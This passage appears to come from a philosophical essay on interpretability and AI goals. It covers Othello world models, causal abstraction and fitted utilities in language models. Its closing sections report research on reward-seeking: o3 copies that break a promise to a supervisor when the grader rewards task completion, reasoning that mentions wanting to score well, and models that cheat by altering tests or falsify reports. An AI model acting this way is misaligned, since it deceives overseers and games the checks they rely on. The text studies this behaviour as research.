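They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. They still got about 26 percent wrong on the untrained network, so the extra layer alone can't explain their success.

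To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to edit several layers because later layers partly restored the original colour. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

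In another 1,000 cases, the researchers edited the network's internal board into a position that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those positions. The edits also made it wrong about the real game. When a disc was actually white, the network predicted moves that would have been legal if the disc were black. Its internal board therefore seems to meet two requirements that some philosophers set for representation, that the system uses it and that it can be wrong.

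### Black and white, or mine and theirs?

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a complicated, nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler, linear representation by training probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. These probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75 percent for linear probes trained on black and white.

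For example, suppose one activation is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Black plays the odd-numbered moves.

| Move | Disc | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Black | +1 |
| Odd | White | −1 |
| Even | Black | −1 |
| Even | White | +1 |

A linear probe can read ownership from this activation, but it can't read colour, because +1 means black on half the moves and white on the other half. Adding an activation for odd and even moves wouldn't help, since a linear probe can't multiply the two activations together, though a probe with an extra layer can combine them. The linear probe's inability to read colour also explains its score of 75 percent. About 53 percent of squares were empty, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about three quarters of the time.

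Ownership is also a more useful category for this task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once we state it using "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, which left slightly fewer errors than the original method (0.10 rather than 0.12). They also found parts of the network that used only the current player's earlier moves, or only the opponent's.

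The original edits worked even though their category was slightly wrong. On any one move, turning a white disc black is the same as turning an opponent's disc into the player's own, or the reverse. The difference shows only across moves, because the same "mine" vector works on every turn, while a "black" vector would have to change direction each time. A researcher can therefore correctly predict the effects of an edit using a category that is close to the network's own but not the same. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven different language models trained on Othello learned very similar board features, which suggests that the original network was not unusual.

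### Does the network know the rule for legal moves?

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common as the game went on. A network that works out the board and then finds the legal moves should have the board right first. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simple rules of thumb might be enough to find the moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

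The network might have no general rule for legal moves, only many local ones. One might be "C4 is legal if D4 holds their disc and E4 holds mine", with a similar rule for every other square and direction. The successful edits are compatible with this, because the local rules could all use the same record of D4, and changing that record would then change the moves the network predicts in the right way. The edits are good evidence that the network represents discs, but much weaker evidence that it represents a general rule for trapping them.

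We can investigate this using Davies's requirement for tacit knowledge. If a shared mechanism detects trapped discs across the whole board, damaging it should cause mistakes everywhere. If there are only local rules, researchers should be able to destroy the one for C4 without affecting the others.

### Swapping part of a sum

Li and Nanda needed a probe to work out how to change the activations. Researchers can also copy part of the network's state from a run on a different input. This is an *interchange intervention*, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines as running a model on one input, the *base*, with chosen variables set to the values they would have on another input, the *source*.

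Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly. It might use either of two procedures:

- (a + b) + c
- a + (b + c)

They always give the same answer, so testing the network with sums can't show which one it uses. The problem has the same form as Quine's puzzle about how to divide ABC.

We suspect that a certain internal state carries a + b. The base input is 1, 2 and 3, which adds up to 6, and the source input is 4, 6 and 9, which adds up to 19. We run the network on the source, copy the state, and put it into the run on the base. If the state carries a + b, this replaces 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 6 = 10, and the network should then add c from the base, which is 3, to get 13. If the state carries something else, we should get a different answer.

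| What the copied state carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| The final answer | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable and changing the matching state always have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. For the sum, this seems to be the kind of evidence that Quine wanted about ABC and that nobody could get by asking speakers.

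### Gaps in sentences

Researchers have also used swaps to look for grammatical categories. In *I wonder what the lion ate*, the word *what* stands for the thing eaten, so nothing follows *ate*. Linguists call *what* the filler and the missing object the gap. *It was the gazelle that the lion ate* looks quite different, but in most theories it also has a filler and a gap. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models treat such sentences alike.

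They used pairs of sentences that differ in one place. *I know who the man liked* can end there, but *I know that the man liked* needs an object, such as *him*. If the model's state at some word records that a filler (here, *who*) has not yet been matched with its gap (the empty object position after *liked*), copying that record from the *who* sentence into the *that* sentence should make the model predict a full stop instead of *him*.

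The record might be spread across thousands of activations that also carry other information. To find it, Boguraev and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction in the activations and leaves the model's weights fixed. If **b** is the list of activations for the base, **s** the list for the source, and **a** a direction of length 1, the edited activations are

**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

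**s**·**a** measures how far the source activations extend along the direction **a**. The edit moves the base activations the same distance along **a** and changes nothing else. Training adjusts **a** until the edit produces the answer the researchers want.

They studied seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses, in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh, using 400 test sentences for the smallest model. They also tried the directions on two kinds of sentence without fillers. One tested subject-verb agreement (*is* or *are*), and the other used verbs like *ran* and *liked*, where the verb determines whether a full stop or *him* should follow. A direction that only made full stops more likely would have worked on these verbs too.

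In one-clause sentences, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the held-out constructions than on either control, at every word position tested. So the model seems to use something shared across constructions to handle fillers and gaps. But the effect was weaker when training and test sentences differed in whether the filler was animate, as with *who* and *what*, which linguists don't usually expect to matter. Directions from one-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences. The linguists' category seems similar to the model's but not identical, as with black and white in Othello. Boguraev and colleagues caution that nobody has settled how consistent such behaviour must be to count as following a rule, and that people may be inconsistent too.

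Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, on fifteen languages and four models. They trained directions in one language and tested them in others, for gaps and for two kinds of agreement. The directions worked significantly better across languages than on controls, including one with random labels like those used to check probes. They worked best between languages with similar syntax.

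This partly avoids Stich's worry about linguists who make their grammars resemble one another. A linguist can often adjust an analysis of English until it fits Italian, but these researchers fixed the direction in one language, and it might have had no effect when tested in another. The result doesn't show that the languages share anything in human speakers, because a single model learned all of them with the same weights and might reuse a mechanism wherever that helps prediction.

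### When the mapping does the adding

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the mapping can be. A network that has never learned to add could have memorised a table with an entry for every combination of three numbers, and its state could record only which entry it is using. This network would be the arithmetical version of Evans's phrasebook speaker.

We can still match it to (a + b) + c. For each state, we look up the entry, add a and b ourselves, and say that the state represents the result. To swap 10 into the run on 1, 2 and 3, we need a state where a + b is 10 and c is still 3, such as the state for 1, 9 and 3. When we put the network into that state, it outputs 13, as the algorithm would after the same swap. Another mapping would match the same network to a + (b + c). The test succeeds only because we did the adding when we built the mapping.

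Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if mappings can be arbitrarily complicated, swaps of this kind can be used to match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that would produce it. They argue that real networks come close enough to meeting these assumptions.

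They also trained such mappings on real networks. One task was to complete sentences like *Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to*, where the answer is *Juana*. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With complicated mappings, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

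The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must have the right structure. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock gets slightly warmer each second. If we call the rock's temperature A in the first and third seconds and B in the second and fourth, the rock has gone through the same steps as the program.

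The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened with a different input or in a different state, and our labels for the rock leave that out. Causal abstraction tests for this by requiring the right result after every swap. Sutter and colleagues show that the reply isn't enough if any mapping is allowed. Their result is much narrower than Putnam's because it doesn't cover a rock, which neither keeps a complete record of its inputs nor produces the right answers. However, a network with random weights also passed the test, even though it doesn't produce the right answers either.

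### Are simple mappings safe?

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. This would exclude our mapping for the memorised table, unless the network's states happened to be arranged so that a simple mapping fit them. When Sutter and colleagues used linear mappings for the sentences about giving, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task, as it should in a good test.

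However, researchers would have to know in advance that networks encode things simply. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly encoded variable in a large pretrained language model, but that small networks trained to repeat sequences use nonlinear encodings. The Othello board also seemed to be encoded nonlinearly until Nanda and colleagues tried a better category for describing it.

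Changing even a single direction can give misleading evidence about what it represents. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a small network that returns its input number unchanged. It has three hidden units. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is 0 for every input, but the network would add twice any other value to the output. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output. The table shows several ways of copying hidden values from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

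| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copy unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copy along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Copy all of units 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copying unit 3 works because that unit carries the number. Copying along the halfway direction also gives the right output, but in a way the network never would by itself. The runs differ along this direction only because of unit 1, which affects nothing. The edit spreads that difference equally over units 1 and 2, and so switches on unit 2, which the network otherwise never uses.

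Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, which had to complete sentences much like the one about Juana and Kristi. They edited the model to make it behave as if the names had come in the other order, then measured how much of its preference for the right name disappeared. A loss of 100 percent would mean that the model favoured neither name.

| What they copied | Neurons of one layer | Residual stream |
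|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| One trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying the neurons' activity along one direction removed nearly half of the model's preference, although copying all of their activity slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that couldn't influence the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, and the researchers accept that this direction shows how the model tracks the order of the names.

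Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that good explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the real cases come from how Makelov's team trained and tested their directions. Makelov and colleagues partly concede the point about the definition, since we could describe the tiny network's hidden units using different axes, and the halfway direction would then take the role of unit 3. They think this isn't an option in GPT-2, where it would require mixing activations from separate components. They also admit that a layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that so many layers would.

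Some of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. If we want to control a network, an edit that reliably works is good enough. If we want to know what a state represents when nobody is editing it, Makelov's objection is serious. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, as the halfway edit does when it sets unit 2 to 2. The edits that produced impossible Othello boards presumably did this too, so leaving the natural range doesn't by itself make an edit misleading. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network we don't know which edits succeed for the right reason.

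### When a part does more than the whole

Larger effects can be a warning sign too. In the tiny network, copying the whole difference between the two runs raises the output from 1 to 5. If we copy only along a direction that weights all three units equally, each unit rises by 8/3 and the output becomes 9, which is twice the change we get from copying the whole difference. Copying the remaining directions as well would bring the output back down to 5.

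*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common. On a standard set of grammatical tasks, directions from distributed alignment search typically score two to three times as high as copying the whole state. The usual training rewards an edit, without limit, for making the desired answer more likely, so it tends to select directions with exaggerated effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

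The experiments on fillers and gaps used the usual training, so the sizes of their effects are probably a poor measure of how much the models rely on each direction. Their main comparison is more reliable, because the same exaggerated directions had much less effect on the controls. Claims about exactly where in the sentence a model holds the information are less reliable, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions could have an effect even where copying the whole state had no detectable effect.

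### Several explanations of one network

So far we have assumed that a good enough test would rule out all but one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logical steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right one is, and output 1 if either is true.

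They tested two such procedures against the network. Both could be matched to its neurons in ways that passed every swap, and there were 159 such matches in total. They then started from the network instead, looking for parts that could compute XOR on their own and asking what each neuron in those parts might be doing. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

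These numbers overstate the conflict somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different neurons, but a network could easily hold two copies of an intermediate result, and both would be real. The fact that different procedures passed is more troubling. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise that the researchers added, so there are few different swaps that an explanation could fail. When they trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. The researchers who separated the clock and pizza methods of addition had far more behaviour to examine.

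Méloux and colleagues ask whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's. Similarly, an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour may be useful even if it has rivals. But if we want to know which procedure the network uses, we have to rule the rivals out. When two procedures pass every available swap, preferring the simpler one doesn't show that the network uses it. Quine's linguist had the same problem with two equivalent grammars.

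### New inputs and new edits

Testing mappings on inputs unlike those used to build them can expose some bad ones. The complicated mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained did well on new sentences containing familiar names, but badly on sentences containing only new names. An ordinary set of unseen test sentences would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The halfway direction in the tiny network would pass this test, because it gives the right output for every pair of numbers. But if the direction carried the number, copying all of units 1 and 2 should transfer the number too, since that copy includes the direction. Instead, the output stays at 1. Unless some signals cancel out, this is good evidence that the direction doesn't carry the number, and it comes from an edit that wasn't used to find the direction.

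The Othello edits do well by this standard. Nanda and colleagues trained their directions only to read the board, so the effect on the network's moves was a real prediction, although they did choose how far to push the activations. They predicted that pushing towards "empty" would make the network behave as if a disc had never been there, and the average number of errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for discs captured on the latest move. Subtracting it should make the network treat a disc as if it hadn't been captured, and doing so reduced the average from 1.69 to 0.49. This prediction held less completely, so the network may also get information about captures in some way that this direction misses.

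## Does a model whose choices fit a goal represent that goal?

Researchers could edit the Othello network's board because they already knew what a board looks like, but nobody knows what a goal looks like inside a network. People still describe AI models as preferring some outcomes to others, or as trying to please whoever marks their work, and these descriptions can predict a model's behaviour well. The most exact descriptions come from decision theory, which describes a chooser by assigning each outcome a number, called its *utility*.

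### A horse, a kayak and a mug

Suppose a woman can win a horse, a kayak or a mug, and likes them in that order. We can set the utility of the horse at 1 and the mug at 0, but any number in between would fit her ranking of the kayak. To find the kayak's utility, we ask whether she would rather have the kayak for certain or a gamble that gives her the horse with probability p and the mug otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and the kayak if p is close to 0. If she doesn't mind either way when p is 0.6, the kayak's utility is 0.6.

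We can now predict her choice between any two gambles on these prizes. Wherever a gamble offers the kayak, we replace it with a 60 percent chance of the horse, which she likes just as much. If a gamble gives her the horse with probability h and the kayak with probability k, her total chance of the horse becomes

h + 0.6k

This is also the gamble's *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of the horse or the mug has an expected utility of 0.5. A 90 percent chance of the kayak, with the mug otherwise, has 0.54, so she will choose the kayak gamble.

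In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can do this for anyone whose choices meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- Her preferences never run in a circle.
- For any prize between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.
- If she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both in the same proportion doesn't reverse her preference.

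The theorem lets us derive a utility function from the woman's choices, but not work out how she makes them. If all the probabilities are multiples of a tenth, there are 66 possible gambles on the three prizes and 2,145 pairs of different gambles. A machine could store which gamble to choose from each pair. Its choices would maximise expected utility, but it would have no separate record of a kayak's utility. We also choose the scale of the utility function. Utilities of 20, 16 and 10 describe the woman's choices just as well as 1, 0.6 and 0.

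Still, if choices among hundreds of outcomes fit a single ranking, something must be keeping them consistent. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes would avoid a circle six times out of eight (a circle is choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A). With hundreds of outcomes, she would almost certainly produce one.

### What economists mean by an agent

Some economists are satisfied if a goal fits an agent's choices, whether or not the agent represents that goal. The philosopher Ross (2006), in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, argues that in modern mainstream theory an agent is anything whose behaviour we can model well with a few consistency conditions. A firm or a country can be an agent. Ross's favourite examples are insects, because an insect doesn't seem to reverse its preferences during its life. People do, so one person may be several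 agents in turn, and Ross thinks people are more like countries than insects. On this view, utility organises the description of behaviour, much as fitness does in the study of populations, and isn't a force or a quantity inside anything.

This is close to Dennett's view of real patterns, and it makes it easy to test whether a language model has a utility function, by fitting one and checking how well it predicts the model's choices. But the machine with 2,145 stored answers would also pass, so we need a further test to find out whether a goal guides a model.

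### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter regardless of which outcome it labels.

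The answers to a question often varied, so they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), or about 73 percent.

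They fitted these numbers to the choices in some pairs and used them to predict the choices in others. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. The fit was generally better for more capable models. In the largest ones, the chance that three outcomes formed a circle fell below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for choices made by coin toss.

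Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved in each country and calculated the numbers at which GPT-4o would favor neither country. By this measure, it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, "suggesting the emergence of genuine internal utilities". The later conference version leaves out the word "genuine", and in an appendix they call utilities a "coordinate system" for whatever values an agent has, which sounds closer to Ross's view.

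### When "no preference" is an option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries with GPT-4o. When the model had to favour one country in each pair, its choices again produced a ranking. When they added a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all eleven countries scored the same.

Other models also often choose a neutral option when they have one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. A forced choice makes all of these cases look like preferences.

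Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which their utility model treats as indifference. But a habit of picking one letter can't fully explain the ranking of countries in Khan's forced choices, since Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both orders. GPT-4o may lean slightly towards some countries and still choose "No preference" when it can, as a person might. Or it may have learned to say that all lives are equal whenever the question allows it. There's no clear reason to think that only one of the formats reveals its real values.

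In a separate experiment on opinion surveys, Khan and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. But Mazeika and colleagues tried seven languages, typing errors, rephrased questions and different labels for the options, and found that the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

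These findings are compatible because large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a free kayak, will dominate a correlation across all the outcomes. The small differences between nationalities could change a good deal without lowering it much. So the broad ranking seems fairly stable, but the exchange rates for lives look much more like an artifact of method.

Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that they ask which observation about the world a model would prefer without specifying what the world is otherwise like. A model that assumed cancer had already been cured might give "cancer has been cured" a low utility, even though it would give curing cancer a high one.

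### Utilities in the activations

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models by giving a model one outcome at a time and training linear probes to predict that outcome's utility from the activations. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probe's utilities predicted the model's choices with near-chance accuracy. In one with 70 billion, they were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

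This adds to the evidence from the behavioural fit. The machine with a stored answer for each pair of gambles wouldn't need to work out anything about the kayak until it received the alternative. The larger Llama model seems to contain information about how an outcome will fare before the alternative appears, as we would expect if it evaluated each outcome separately and then compared the results.

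But the probe could be reading some other feature from which utilities are easy to predict, such as how pleasant the outcome sounds or how much money it involves. The same researchers had a Llama model imitate politicians, and fitted utilities to those answers too. A further control would be to test whether a probe can predict Donald Trump's utilities from the model's ordinary activations as easily as the model's own. If it can, the original result would show only that the activations describe the outcomes in enough detail to predict many people's choices.

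The probe experiment also didn't change any activations. If the state it found is a utility, raising the kayak's utility should make the model choose the kayak over every outcome that now has a lower utility, and over no others. Until someone gets that result, the evidence for inner utilities is weaker than the evidence for the Othello board.

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. When they asked it open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire, it named the outcome with the highest of its new utilities 30.0 percent of the time. Before the training, it had named the outcome with the highest of its old utilities 36.6 percent of the time. This resembles Davies's test of whether a revision spreads to everything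 that shares a cause, but it isn't a strong version, because the model already agreed with the assembly on most questions and many of its favourite outcomes may not have changed.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Perhaps the utilities guide only answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities in much the same way, and these predicted 94.4 percent of the remaining choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

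Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do both better and worse work in other conditions. Telling them how important it was to perform well produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written for no cause.

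Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences needn't work as incentives. That seems right for the outcomes they used, though a conscientious translator who prefers some clients to others might also do equally good work for any client she didn't find repugnant. The fitted utilities are rather like the aversion in Evans's rat, which affects only what the rat eats. If something in these models does encode the utilities, it seems to serve a much narrower range of purposes than a person's preferences do.

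### Pleasing the grader

In each example so far, one description fits the choices, but sometimes two fit equally well. Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives high scores to what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores will behave just like one that aims to do what the developers want.

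Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate these goals. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted the quotation marks. If R is the proportion of programs that mostly use single marks, the measure is

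R(grader wants single, leaders want double) − R(grader wants double, leaders want single)

A model's score is positive if it follows the grader, negative if it follows the leaders, and zero if it always uses single marks out of habit, no matter how well that habit worked in training.

The task itself didn't state the preferences, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. The documents never describe a model obeying anyone, so the copies had no example to imitate.

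The documents need to describe both parties' preferences. In early trials they described only one party's, and the method failed even on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned that European law required a certain style of code, reasoned that the leaders would want to comply, and adopted the style. When the documents described opposed preferences, the method usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training hadn't worked very well.

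### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the copies followed the grader's preferences more as training went on. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leaders, their choices changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later copies were just better at absorbing documents.

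Another version of the test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

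| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was honest when the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leaders wanted the task finished. Anyone who tested it only under those conditions would have thought it trustworthy. The researchers found a similar pattern when the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

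They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. These results matter because Højmark and colleagues hadn't made these models, whereas they had adjusted their own documents and training many times to make the method reliable.

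The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning can also change more than researchers intend, as it did in the networks trained on orbits. But both copies received the same kind of training with the preferences exchanged, so general damage should affect them about equally.

### How is the goal encoded?

Pleasing the grader and obeying the developers are easier to separate than Quine's two grammars, which allow the same sentences under all conditions. The two goals lead to the same behaviour only while the model has learned that the grader and the developers want the same thing. The documents change what it has learned, so the goals then lead to different behaviour, much as a new move in Othello separates "black" from "mine". The test also rules out a model that has only acquired habits the grader happened to reward, since those habits wouldn't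 reverse when the documents did.

So the late copy of o3 very probably has some inner state that carries information about what the grader wants and affects what the model does. But it could have such a state without representing the goal of pleasing the grader. Suppose a machine had a record of the grader's wishes and wiring that carried out whatever the record contained. The record could be wrong, and we could edit it. But the machine would have its goal because of how the wiring used the record, and it wouldn't need to contain any statement like "do what the grader wants".

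The test also doesn't show why the grader's wishes affect the model's choices. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified so that it can protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking. To tell these motivations apart, researchers would need documents about situations where they conflict, such as one where a high score leads to the model's replacement.

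Sometimes a model writes the goal down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two copies of o3 mentioned graders in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of cases, and one wrote that it would break its promise because it wanted to score well. If such a sentence helps cause what the model does next, it is an explicit representation of the goal, at least while the model is using it. But the copies aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of cases, so they must sometimes have done so without writing about graders.

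For those cases, researchers have to look at activations. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which pushing activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. The work on utilities lacks this kind of intervention, which is good evidence that the model uses information about graders. But the intervention would have the same effect whether the model stored the goal as a rule or acted on whatever it learned about its grader without storing such a rule.
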